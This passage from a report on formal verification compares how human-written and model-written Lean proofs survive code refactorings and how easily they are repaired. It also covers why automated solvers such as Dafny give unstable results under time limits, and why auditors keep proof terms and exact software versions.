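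| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Swap two operands, such as `a + b` to `b + a` | 18.2% | 54.5% | 60.6% | 57.6% |
| Reverse a condition and exchange its two branches | 66.7% | 100% | 90.0% | 87.5% |

One of the programs returns the last digit of a number. Its human-written proof begins by replacing the function's name with its definition and then simplifies the calculation. After someone moves the calculation into a helper function, the first step produces only the helper's name, and Lean gives an error because it can't simplify anything. Nearly all the human-written proofs begin this way, which explains why so few still worked.

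On the 21 to 25 short programs that had both model-written and human-written proofs, the models' proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often. But this is a small sample, and the people who wrote the human proofs only wanted to show that the tasks were sound.

Most of the broken proofs were easy to repair. Some had failed after code was moved into a helper function, and many of these could be fixed by changing a single name, such as by adding the helper function to the list of definitions to replace. Among the proofs suitable for this repair, it fixed 51 of 54 human proofs and 58 of 85 model proofs. A model that can write a proof from scratch can often write a new one to replace a broken one.

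A broken proof can also make the checker reject a correct program, which delays the team but doesn't let a bad program through. The danger is that a team with a deadline might then skip the proof for one release, or weaken the specification until the old proof passes. An auditor should check that the specification file hasn't changed, which takes one hash comparison, and that the proof belongs to the version in use.

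### Solvers with a time limit

Programmers who use tools such as Dafny and Why3 usually don't have to write proofs. The tools turn the program and its specification into formulas and pass them to an automated solver, which searches for a proof. Teams often store only the program and its annotations, so an auditor who wants to confirm the result has to repeat the search.

A search can end differently when it is repeated, because the solver may run out of time on a slower computer or a new version may try its methods in another order. Mandiga and Li point to Mariposa, an earlier project that measured how solvers' results change when someone alters a formula without changing its meaning. The model checker that gave inconsistent results on C++ programs had the same kind of problem.

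Timeouts also make failures hard to diagnose. Danial and Khan's model failed to verify a simple sorting function when the solver ran out of time after the tenth attempt. Fang and Xiong repeated their RISC-V task with Dafny instead of Rocq, and the agent didn't finish the verification in 30 minutes. They think this is because Rocq shows exactly what remains to be proved after a failed step, while Dafny's solver often just timed out. They ran each tool only once, so this is only weak evidence that interactive provers suit agents better.

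An auditor who has a stored proof can check it without having to search for one. Necula and Lee's prover wrote out every successful proof in full, so the receiver never had to run the prover. Lean and Rocq work similarly. The author writes a script of commands, some of which search for a proof, and the system turns the script into a proof term, a complete record of the reasoning, which the kernel then checks.

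The script can still stop working when a new version changes one of its commands. Mandiga and Li therefore fixed the exact versions of Lean and its mathematics library for all their tests. An auditor who may need to repeat the check years later should keep the proof term with a checker that can read it, or the script with the exact software that ran it.

Even a deterministic checker can run out of time or memory on a very large proof. Mandiga and Li stopped Lean after 300 seconds per file. An auditor should record such a case as "not checked" and try again with a higher limit, because a timeout doesn't show whether the proof is valid.

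Teams that prefer automated solvers can reduce the problem by keeping the solver's exact version and setting a step limit. Some solvers can also write out a proof when they succeed, which a small checker can confirm without repeating the search.
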